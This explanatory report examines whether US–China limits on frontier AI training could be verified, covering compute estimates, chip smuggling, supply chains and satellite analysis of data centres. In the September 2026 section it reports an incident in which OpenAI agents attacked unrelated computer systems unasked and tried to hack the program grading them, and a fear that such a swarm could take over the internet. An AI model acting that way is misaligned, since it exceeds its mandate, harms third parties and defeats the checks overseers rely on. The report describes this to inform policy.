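# Whether limits on advanced AI training could be verified with China

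## The question and the argument for feasibility

In arms control, verification means checking that the parties to an agreement keep it. Since about 2020, a small field of engineers and policy researchers has asked whether states could verify an agreement on artificial intelligence. The most important case is the United States and China, whose companies build the strongest AI models. The question is whether each government could check that the other was not training models beyond an agreed limit. No such limit binds either country today. Supporters of a limit think the equipment needed for AI development is too big to hide. Sceptics think China could cheat, or that neither government would let the other look closely enough to detect cheating.

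### Training runs and compute

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, and a training run is the process that sets them. The numbers start out random. The model receives a piece of text and guesses the next fragment, and an algorithm then adjusts every number slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After trillions of fragments, and further practice on tasks, the model can write software or prove theorems. Running the finished model to produce answers or actions is called inference. The same chips can do both training and inference, so it is hard to tell from outside which one they are doing.

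Compute is the computing power used in training and inference, and specialised chips supply most of it. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per number in the model for each fragment of text. A model with 400 billion numbers trained on 15 trillion fragments, roughly the dimensions of Meta's largest Llama model of 2024, would therefore take 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. One chip doing 400 trillion useful operations a second would need almost 3,000 years to do this, while 16,000 such chips working together would need about two months.

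Developers pay for this because ability tends to rise with compute, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. A frontier model (one of the most capable in existence at a given time) therefore tends to come from a developer with an enormous number of chips. In a policy paper on competition with China, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, calls compute "the most important ingredient" for developing them. Anthropic lobbies for controls on chip exports, so it has an interest in saying this, but the arithmetic above does not depend on its claim. One well-known shortcut is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This takes less compute than reaching the same ability independently, but someone has to build the stronger model first.

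### What a verification regime does

A verification regime is the set of agreed rules, inspections, instruments and institutions by which parties check each other's compliance. Some of its tools, such as satellites and signals intelligence, let a state watch others without their consent. Diplomats call these national technical means. An on-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors whom the host has agreed to admit. Two other tools are specific to AI. Chip accounting tracks advanced chips from the factory to the data centre to detect any that go missing. Workload verification checks what the chips in a known data centre are doing.

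Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists examples of what a workload check might establish: that certain chips are doing inference and no training, that they are running a specific model that has passed agreed tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. Amodo builds tools for such checks and is not a neutral judge of their prospects, but its list shows how narrow the claims can be. In principle, an inspector could confirm any of them without seeing the model or the customers' data.

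Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact doesn't require trust, as long as each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Without that confidence, a side that held back would lose to the other.

A verification regime most needs to detect covert projects, meaning AI development that a state hides in breach of the agreement. How quickly it must detect them depends on breakout time, the time a cheating state needs to gain a decisive advantage once it starts breaking the rules. If the breakout time is twelve months and inspectors notice after three, the other side has nine months to react. If they notice after eleven, it has only one month, and the regime is nearly worthless even though it detected the project. A regime therefore needs to catch dangerous violations early, but it does not need to catch every violation.

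Even if inspectors detect a violation early, enforcement requires somebody with the power and the will to act on what they find. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes this point about a proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies on the model of bank supervisors, arguing that the supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. No higher government can penalize the United States or China, so the injured party would have to do it by cutting off trade or chips, or by restarting its own training. Restarting would help only if the cheater were not already too far ahead.

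### The argument, with its objections

The case for feasibility comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Few firms and governments can train frontier models, because few have enough compute. The main objection is that distillation and better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires, so the list of capable actors grows.
2. The data centres that hold this compute are large, draw a great deal of power and are therefore visible. Against this, a determined state could scatter its chips over smaller sites, and a photograph of a known site does not show what the chips inside are computing.
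3. The Chinese leadership has reasons of its own to want limits. Chief among them is political security, its term for the safety of Communist Party rule and ideology, which an AI that nobody controls could threaten. But China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, as Salib (2026) objects in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*.
4. A checkable agreement is therefore possible. The objection here is that the United States would have to open its own laboratories to the same checks, and nothing in the premises shows that it would.

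Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the newsletter ChinaTalk early in 2025 that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could make models at or near the frontier. That count is old and comes from a competitor, but the order of magnitude matters more for verification than the exact number, because inspectors can monitor ten organisations much more closely than a thousand.

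Despite his objection, Salib thinks a deal may still be possible. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten what he calls throttling, so that China has a reason to accept a mutual deal. China's consent would then depend partly on American leverage, whereas the usual premise is that the Party would agree because of its own fears.

The argument also rests on an unstated assumption that the agreed limit would be on compute, such as a cap on the FLOP used in any one training run. This assumption seems to be the weakest part of the argument. Scarce chips and visible buildings help a verifier check a compute limit, but they help much less if the limit concerns what a model can do or what its owner does with it afterwards. The industry has not settled which kind of limit it means. The candidates named in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), a discussion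 for the Carnegie Endowment, are capability thresholds, the allocation of computing power, and the division of a company's resources between serving current models and developing new ones.

### Three senses of "feasible"

People who argue about whether verification is feasible are often answering different questions. An engineer may mean that instruments and inspectors could detect a serious violation in time if both sides cooperated. A diplomat is more likely to mean that both governments would accept verification. Someone worried about the next two years means that a verification system could be running before anyone needs it.

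Improving an agreement on one of these tests can make it worse on another. Inspectors with the right to open any rack in any data centre would catch a lot, but no government with military work on its chips would readily admit them. Satellite monitoring alone would be easy to accept and quick to start, but it could miss most of what matters. Technical feasibility also may not last, because a method that would work this year may not work in three years if the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling.

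Leicht and Singer give reasons to doubt technical possibility, political acceptance and timing. Singer calls the science of verification nascent and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible. China's foreign ministry dismissed the September calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering", and President Trump has shown no interest either, although Singer expects that Beijing's position could change if Chinese companies begin to see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Leicht thinks Congress is unlikely to act soon enough. In the argument for feasibility, the premises about chips and data centres concern only technical possibility, and the premise about the Party's fears concerns only acceptance. None of the premises concerns timing, which events in 2026 have made more pressing.

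### Why the question became urgent in September 2026

The first public push came from staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers, who published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July 2026. This short statement asks the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. The signatories argue that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked for the means to carry out a slowdown, which they said the world lacks, rather than for a slowdown itself. The statement had 1,134 signatories on its first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way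 to pace AI*), and Leicht and Singer counted nearly 1,400 by mid-September. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it.

On 12 September Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that two things had changed his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to, and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm, more capable but no better behaved, could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines.

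He proposed three steps:

- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that somebody can confirm it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

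Days before the essay was published, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and publicly accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. By the evening of the essay's publication, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly backed Amodei. Xi Jinping was due in Washington within two weeks. Once the companies' own leaders said they wanted to slow down, the obvious reply was "what about China?"

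Amodei ranked four possible deals with Beijing by difficulty, which Parekh (2026) summarises in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. He thought a ban on using AI for biological weapons was feasible, but that testing models before release through a global standards body would be hard to enforce. He considered a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, modelled on the SALT agreements that capped American and Soviet missiles in the 1970s, to be just on the edge of possible, and a full pause unlikely any time soon.

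Until some such deal exists, Amodei argued, democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's. He wanted to keep that lead as large as possible by selling China no advanced chips or chipmaking equipment and cracking down on smuggling and distillation. He wrote that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world", a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard 2026). Bauschard finds this more asserted than demonstrated, and adds that an overwhelming American lead could make China think its time to act was running out. Chinese commentators were blunter. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy observer cited in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan 2026), noted that Amodei accepts he will eventually need China's cooperation while asking Washington to hold China back. The two aims are not strictly contradictory, since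 pressure can be a way to get a deal, but it is easy to see why Beijing would not regard the proposal as an offer.

Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He later estimated that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Unless export controls extend that lead a good deal, he hopes to gain more time than he thinks democracies can safely give up on their own. The rest would have to come from China slowing down as well, in a way that Americans could verify.

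### What the November essay changed

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which turned the general appeal into an outline for American law. The outline has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier itself. In *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Parekh (2026) describes pacing the frontier as setting thresholds that would block the training or deployment of models whose safety lagged behind their capabilities.

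The speed limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that if six more generations of models separate us from losing control, waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days.

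Amodei's position on China barely changed. He called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, and repeated that the United States should seek coordination with China on safety while maintaining export controls. He also backed three chip-control bills, which Mowshowitz (2026) identifies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

The kind of rule a verifier might have to check has changed. A waiting period restricts how a company uses a finished model, so it applies to inference. During Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, its staff may use the new model for safety and security work but not for research aimed at more capable successors. Neither satellite images nor a complete count of the chips could distinguish these uses. An evaluator working on site with access to the company's internal logs and messages might be able to. Extending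 the rule to China would require comparable access inside Chinese laboratories, or an instrument that could distinguish the two kinds of research.

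## Counts of chips and firms: who can train a frontier model

The argument that limits could be verified starts from the claim that few organisations have enough compute to train a frontier model. Most of the public numbers on this come from one research group, Epoch AI, which estimates them from sales figures, customs records and satellite images. Epoch usually measures compute in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the performance of one Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022, and Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5.

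### Who has the compute

According to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The estimate rests mainly on customs records. Almost every advanced AI chip passes through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit, so trade records can be used to track the chips from there. The Taiwanese outlet SunMedia (2026) reported from the same data that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. It also reported that China had about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but about 10% of their performance, because Chinese buyers depend on weaker chips. Counting chips alone would therefore overstate China's share of computing capacity by almost a factor of two.

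Counting chips by owner gives China a smaller share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) divides estimated sales of the leading chips among buyers, using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates. It estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Adding Epoch's estimate of smuggling would bring the Chinese share to between 8% and 9%, close to the customs figure.

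In September 2026 an article on the coming summit, *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), put China's computing power at one-seventh of America's without naming a source. Dan Wang repeated the ratio in November in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, also without a source. It may come from Epoch's older database of large computing clusters. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* used that database and put the United States' share of computing power at 77.6% and China's at 10.8%, a ratio of 7.2. The October customs estimate yields the same ratio but was published too late to be the source. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that the cluster database covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance at the time, but considered the split between countries broadly representative. The research firm Rhodium compared chips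 installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms and also found a gap of six or seven times. One-seventh is a reasonable rough estimate.

Chinese officials and scientists can cite a much smaller gap. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering told a conference in September that China had 21% of global computing capacity and the United States 46% (Li 2026, *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). Those figures appear to cover all computing, not just AI chips. Negotiators who wanted to cap "compute" would have to agree on a definition before they could negotiate a number.

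Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Google alone held about a quarter. The companies that use the chips often don't own them, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, based on the 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity the company disclosed. OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services suggests a similar figure. Anthropic probably had a million or more, although part of the evidence is an internal memo from OpenAI, its competitor. xAI had perhaps 600,000 to 700,000. Epoch could only guess that the frontier labs at Google and Meta use about half of the compute their parent companies own.

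Together these five developers probably used less than half of the AI compute in operation. The rest serves cloud customers, smaller developers and recommendation systems, and at least some of it could train a large model instead. Inspectors at the five laboratories would know nothing about those chips, so verification would have to cover cloud companies too.

The largest site is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with a little over a million H100-equivalents. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated that Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 81,000, or 7% as many, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. They inferred the campus's power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then calculated how many of the chips Huawei was selling at the time it could power. After a broad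 search, they found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

### How many chips a large run needs

The number of chips a training run needs is its total FLOP divided by the useful FLOP one chip completes during the run. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, around 40% of an H100's rated speed at the usual precision, completes about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). A 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP, nearly thirty times the Llama-sized run described earlier, therefore needs about 320,000 chips.

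The same arithmetic shows how long existing fleets would take, including that of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* describes a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's head, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. That is around 10,000 H100-equivalents.

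| Fleet | H100-equivalents | Days for 10^27 FLOP | Source of the chip estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1.1 million | 26 | Cottier and Bye |
| Amazon's Project Rainier, Indiana (end of 2025) | 500,000 | 58 | Epoch AI |
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | 300,000 | 96 | Epoch AI |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 357 | Cottier and Bye |
| DeepSeek's Huawei chips | 10,000 | 2,900 | Tech Buzz China |

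DeepSeek has other hardware, since China's top developers still relied mainly on Nvidia chips when Blablová and Rahman surveyed them in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. But the premise looks right for a run of this size. Poleg calculated in *Old/New* that developers in the United States and China account for nearly all the training compute in Epoch's database of notable models. 320,000 H100-equivalents would be about a sixth of China's total at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. It is hard to imagine anyone gathering that many there without the government noticing.

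But a cheater who spread the same run over a year instead of ninety days would need far fewer chips, just under 80,000, or roughly Horinger's total. Many governments and companies could also afford a ninety-day run if somebody would rent them the chips. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, and ninety days at that price comes to less than $4 billion.

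The formula also depends on what counts as a FLOP. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* follows Epoch's convention, which adds initial training and later fine-tuning together and does not adjust for precision. An H100 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a developer who can train with 8-bit numbers needs about half as many chips for the same FLOP. A treaty would also have to specify whether the limit includes the inference a developer runs to generate training data. If the limit excluded that inference, a developer could move a good deal of work outside it.

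### Where the supply chain narrows

Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips, but a foundry, nearly always TSMC in Taiwan, prints the circuits onto silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into dies. Printing the finest circuits requires extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands sells. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. TSMC then mounts the dies and memory on one base, a process called CoWoS.

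Design is the least concentrated step, since Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei all have their own AI chips. The later steps have very few suppliers. Epoch's data on chip components cover TSMC's advanced wafers, its CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory. A treaty body could do something similar with the companies' actual records. If it registered every finished unit leaving TSMC's packaging lines and every memory stack leaving the three memory makers, it would have a nearly complete list of new advanced chips made outside China. It would still have to find the chips already sold, which totaled 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

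Controls have failed badly even at the narrowest point in the chip supply chain. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that TSMC made about 3 million dies for Huawei, which ordered them through a Chinese proxy company. RAND blames a lack of basic due diligence and estimates that the dies gave China computing power equal to about a million H100s, enough for three training runs of the size above at once. The highest smuggling estimates available to RAND at the time were only tens of thousands of chips.

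### What China makes at home

Foreign customs records would not show chips that China both makes and uses. Huawei designs most of the important ones, under the name Ascend, and the Chinese foundry SMIC makes them. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that export controls on chipmaking equipment have kept SMIC at 7-nanometre circuits, an older generation. Even if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026, an assumption the Council considers very aggressive, they would provide only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's output.

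Other estimates are similar or lower. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia this year, and thinks the share could stay around 1% through 2028 if Huawei has to rely on Chinese-made memory. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million from the United States. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gave a more favorable assessment of Huawei's factories, projecting that they could make millions of chips in a year, but it also projected that memory would be the next bottleneck.

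A verifier needs the absolute number of chips rather than these percentages, which matter for predicting who will win a production race. A factory that produces 1% or 2% as much as America could still supply a covert project. The range Feith cites converts to between 155,000 and 400,000 H100-equivalents, so one year of Huawei's output might be enough for a 10^27 FLOP training run in ninety days, and would certainly be enough for one lasting a year.

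It is unclear how much of this output is domestic. By the estimates Cottier and Bye use, Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 of the older 910B by the end of March 2026. Each 910C contains two dies, so the total is around 2.4 million dies, fewer than TSMC reportedly supplied. But SMIC has also been making Ascend dies, and some of TSMC's may be unusable or still in storage. An estimate of SMIC's capacity based on Huawei's sales could therefore be far too high or far too low. Inspectors would need access to SMIC and to China's memory factories to resolve this uncertainty.

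### Smuggled chips and rented ones

American export controls are the closest existing thing to chip accounting. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute there. The estimate combines two methods. In the first, the researchers added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 in total, and scaled that up to account for undetected cases. Their central guess, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion, was that a quarter of the smuggling had been detected. In the second, they multiplied the number of grey-market dealers in China by the volume each seemed to handle. The first method gave 530,000 and the second 700,000. These results are fairly close, but each depends on a guess about how much smuggling stays hidden. The 90% interval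 for the combined estimate runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Even the bottom of that range is nearly enough for the ninety-day run. But many of the chips reached China in small lots. One vendor told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. A covert project would have to gather such chips from their buyers, which would be harder to keep secret than the smuggling was.

Some of the smuggling left traces in ordinary records. China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia reported $0.6 billion of exports. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, interprets this mismatch as a sign of smuggling. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that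 the US Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the responsible bureau. The department did not restrict exports to the company until 23 November 2026, after the affair had become a scandal.

The smuggling figures are an imperfect guide to leakage under a treaty. Reselling the chips is legal inside China, and Beijing has no reason to help enforce controls aimed at itself. If it agreed to a shared register, it could shut down much of the grey market, and leakage might fall sharply. But the state might also use the grey market to hide its own purchases.

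Instead of smuggling chips, Chinese developers could also rent them in other countries, which American rules generally allowed. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available for commercial rent. That figure covers chips open to all customers, and China's share is uncertain. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 was designed to close this route. According to Rhodium Group, it stops Chinese AI developers from freely renting American compute in overseas data centres and tightens Chinese chip designers' access to foreign foundries. It also adds licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion, mostly in Southeast Asia.

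The rule makes verification harder. When a Chinese company rents from an American cloud provider, the provider knows where the chips are, can record how many the customer uses and for how long, and can switch them off. An American provider can do none of this for chips in Inner Mongolia. Rhodium's more transactional scenario would send Chinese rentals through the big American cloud companies. Its purpose is commercial, but it would also let Americans monitor part of China's training. Hawks would reply that this means selling compute to a rival in order to monitor it. That objection has merit if no agreement is coming, but it is weaker if the aim is to reach an agreement and verify it.

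### What better algorithms do to a fixed limit

A limit written in FLOP relies on FLOP being a rough guide to a model's capability, but developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, through better model designs, cleaner data and more efficient training methods. The rate of improvement is hard to measure, so the table uses several possible halving times for the compute requirement. For each one, it starts from the 320,000-chip run and shows how many of the same chips would be needed to train an equally capable model after three and five years.

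| Requirement halves every | Chips after 3 years | Chips after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 114,000 | 57,000 |
| 1 year | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| 8 months | 14,000 | 1,800 |

Inspectors might find a rogue project with 57,000 chips, but one with 1,800 would fit in part of an ordinary building. The supply of chips is also growing. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that the total has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Three more years at that rate would give the world 36 times as many H100-equivalents. If the number needed to match today's 10^27 FLOP model also halved every year, it would fall from 1.6% of the world's stock to less than 0.01%.

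A fixed limit therefore weakens even if everybody obeys it. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, a developer using 10^27 FLOP can after three years train a model that would have taken 8 × 10^27 FLOP at the start. To hold ability constant, the parties would have to halve the limit every year. Each cut would outlaw training runs that had been legal the year before, and inspectors would have to cover more organisations. A compute limit looks much more useful as a way to delay progress by a few years than as a permanent settlement.

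China's position suggests that AI ability depends only loosely on compute. Its developers have a seventh of the chips but are only months behind. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months, and Chan, in written testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, put it at several months or more. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rate China and the rich democracies as equal in AI models, though they judge the democracies dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. Better algorithms explain only part of why the gap is so small. Smuggled and rented chips also contribute, as does distillation, which American agencies accuse Chinese laboratories of practising systematically.

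Distillation takes little compute because the student model learns from worked solutions that the stronger model's developer spent heavily learning to produce. The computation that generates those solutions also happens in the stronger model's data centre. If an American company serves the model, that computation runs on American chips and looks like ordinary inference, and an inspector in China would see only a modest training run.

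Distillation undermines a mutual limit less than better algorithms do. If the strongest models stop improving, distillation lets trailing developers catch up but is unlikely to take them far beyond that level. Algorithmic progress is not limited by the strongest existing models, and it is much harder to police because a researcher can remember a new training method or store it on a laptop as a few pages of text.

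### What the American lead means for a deal

China's smaller stock of chips would make inspection easier there than in the United States. At the end of 2025, China had fewer than two million H100-equivalents, about as many as two dozen sites the size of Horinger would hold. Chinese inspectors in the United States would have to check several times as many chips, including those of cloud companies that serve thousands of customers. Reciprocal inspection would therefore burden the United States much more than China, and American companies would probably be the first to object.

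The lead also makes it hard to choose a limit both sides would call fair. If the parties froze their total stocks of chips, China would be stuck at a seventh of the American level, and Salib expects it to refuse that kind of permanent second place. An equal cap on the size of any one training run would treat China better, because it could catch up after American companies reached the cap. But the American companies would keep most of their advantage, since they would still have far more compute for experiments, for finding better algorithms and for running the finished models.

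The size of that advantage is also likely to change during negotiations. In Rhodium's scenarios, strict enforcement of the controls doubles the gap to twelve times in 2027. By 2030 it could be anywhere from three to seventeen times, depending on American policy and on how many chips China makes itself. Either government has a reason to delay accepting a cap on chip stocks if it expects the gap to move in its favor.

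## Observation from outside: satellites, power and hidden sites

Customs records and company accounts give a rough count of the chips in a country but not their location. If the United States suspected a covert Chinese project, it would have to find the building, and it would start with national technical means because it can use these without anyone's permission. A site for the 320,000-chip run would draw about 450 megawatts, or 4% of New York City's peak demand. This assumes H100s, which use up to 700 watts each, and that the rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that to 1.4 kilowatts per chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement methods for AI agreements, assumes about one kilowatt per chip, which would put the total at about 320 megawatts.

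### What a satellite can see

Almost all of this power ends up as heat, and the machinery that removes it usually stands on the roof or beside the building. The Federation of American Scientists, which also studies nuclear sites by satellite, has published a guide to recognising this machinery, *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. According to the guide, commercial images with pixels of 50 centimetres or less are sharp enough. The main hall is usually the largest building around, with a flat, pale roof. Rows of narrow emergency diesel generators stand near it, along with a substation, where transformers convert power from the grid. Cooling towers appear as blocks with large round fans on top. A warehouse can have the same roof, but it has trucks and loading bays around its edges instead.

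Satellite images are better for following construction than for watching a finished site. Khazna, which is building a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. FAS found that an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and that the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had first promised to open by the third quarter of 2025, then moved the end of the initial phase to December 2026. A verifier would similarly use images to check what a government declares about its own sites.

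FAS also describes a case in Memphis, where xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus site. Aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35, and xAI began removing the extra ones after public complaints. A satellite could also have counted the turbines, but these photographs were taken on a flight arranged for the purpose, and a similar flight over Inner Mongolia would need Beijing's consent.

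Satellite images can give warning before any chips are running, because data centers take so long to build. Land clearing at Huawei's Horinger campus began in October 2023, and the first building was operating by June 2025, twenty months later, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Other Chinese builders are faster and routinely deliver 100-megawatt facilities in under twelve months, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Even at that pace, a verifier who noticed the land clearing would have most of a year to ask questions before training could begin.

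### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts turn a photograph into a number. They identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans. A statistical model, which Epoch fitted to the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, then estimates how much heat each unit can remove. From this they calculate the power available to the computers, or IT power:

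IT power = number of units × capacity per unit ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. To get the whole site's power, Epoch multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and usually by 1.4 for everyone else.

For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. An error of that size could make the 450-megawatt site appear to be anything from 320 to 630 megawatts. Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. FAS reports that Epoch's estimate for the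 first Colossus site ranged from 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published capacity is 300.

The step from megawatts to chips is less certain because the chips are indoors. Epoch usually infers the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time, then divides the IT power by the power used by one such chip and its share of the server. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* and *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* provide two more Chinese cases to compare with Horinger and with Colossus 2, a very large American site. Epoch now gives a higher figure for Colossus 2 than the one Cottier and Bye used.

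| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Per megawatt | Chips Epoch assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 480 | Huawei 910C, some 910B |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 | 32,000 | 190 | Nvidia H20 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 221 | 123,000 | 560 | Huawei 910C |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 | Nvidia |

Horinger and Zhangbei have almost the same power, but Epoch estimates that Horinger has two and a half times the compute because it assumes that Alibaba uses the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, at Zhangbei. If Alibaba had instead filled Zhangbei with smuggled chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, the site would have six times the compute but could look the same in satellite images.

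The ratios in the second-to-last column also affect how easily China could hide a training run. At Horinger's ratio, 320,000 H100-equivalents need about 670 megawatts before cooling, compared with 270 at Colossus 2's. Export controls that keep China on weaker chips therefore make a covert project larger and easier to find, if it uses those chips.

Cottier and Bye judged whether a building at Horinger was running by looking for water vapour above the cooling towers and coloured ghost images around the fans. The ghost images appear because a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment, and the blades move in between. The researchers left out the campus's north zone, where nearly identical buildings have far fewer cooling towers. They estimated that the equipment on the four remaining buildings could cool 286 megawatts of computers. Epoch then cut that by about a quarter, because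 only 76% of the racks in the district were reportedly in use, and subtracted one building that had not started up. The final figure of 170 megawatts therefore depends partly on an occupancy rate that cannot be checked from satellite images.

### How much the public databases cover

Epoch AI's database began in November 2025 with just over a dozen sites. A year later it listed 99, with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, and Epoch estimated that they held 46% of the world's AI compute (90% interval 30% to 79%). The database covers China much less fully. Globaia's *The Build-out*, an interactive chart of the data, showed that only three of the 86 sites listed in September 2026 were Chinese. The three Chinese sites in the table above total 236,000 H100-equivalents, about 8% of the 2.8 million in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, although ChinaTalk's total includes chips that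 Chinese firms use remotely through the cloud.

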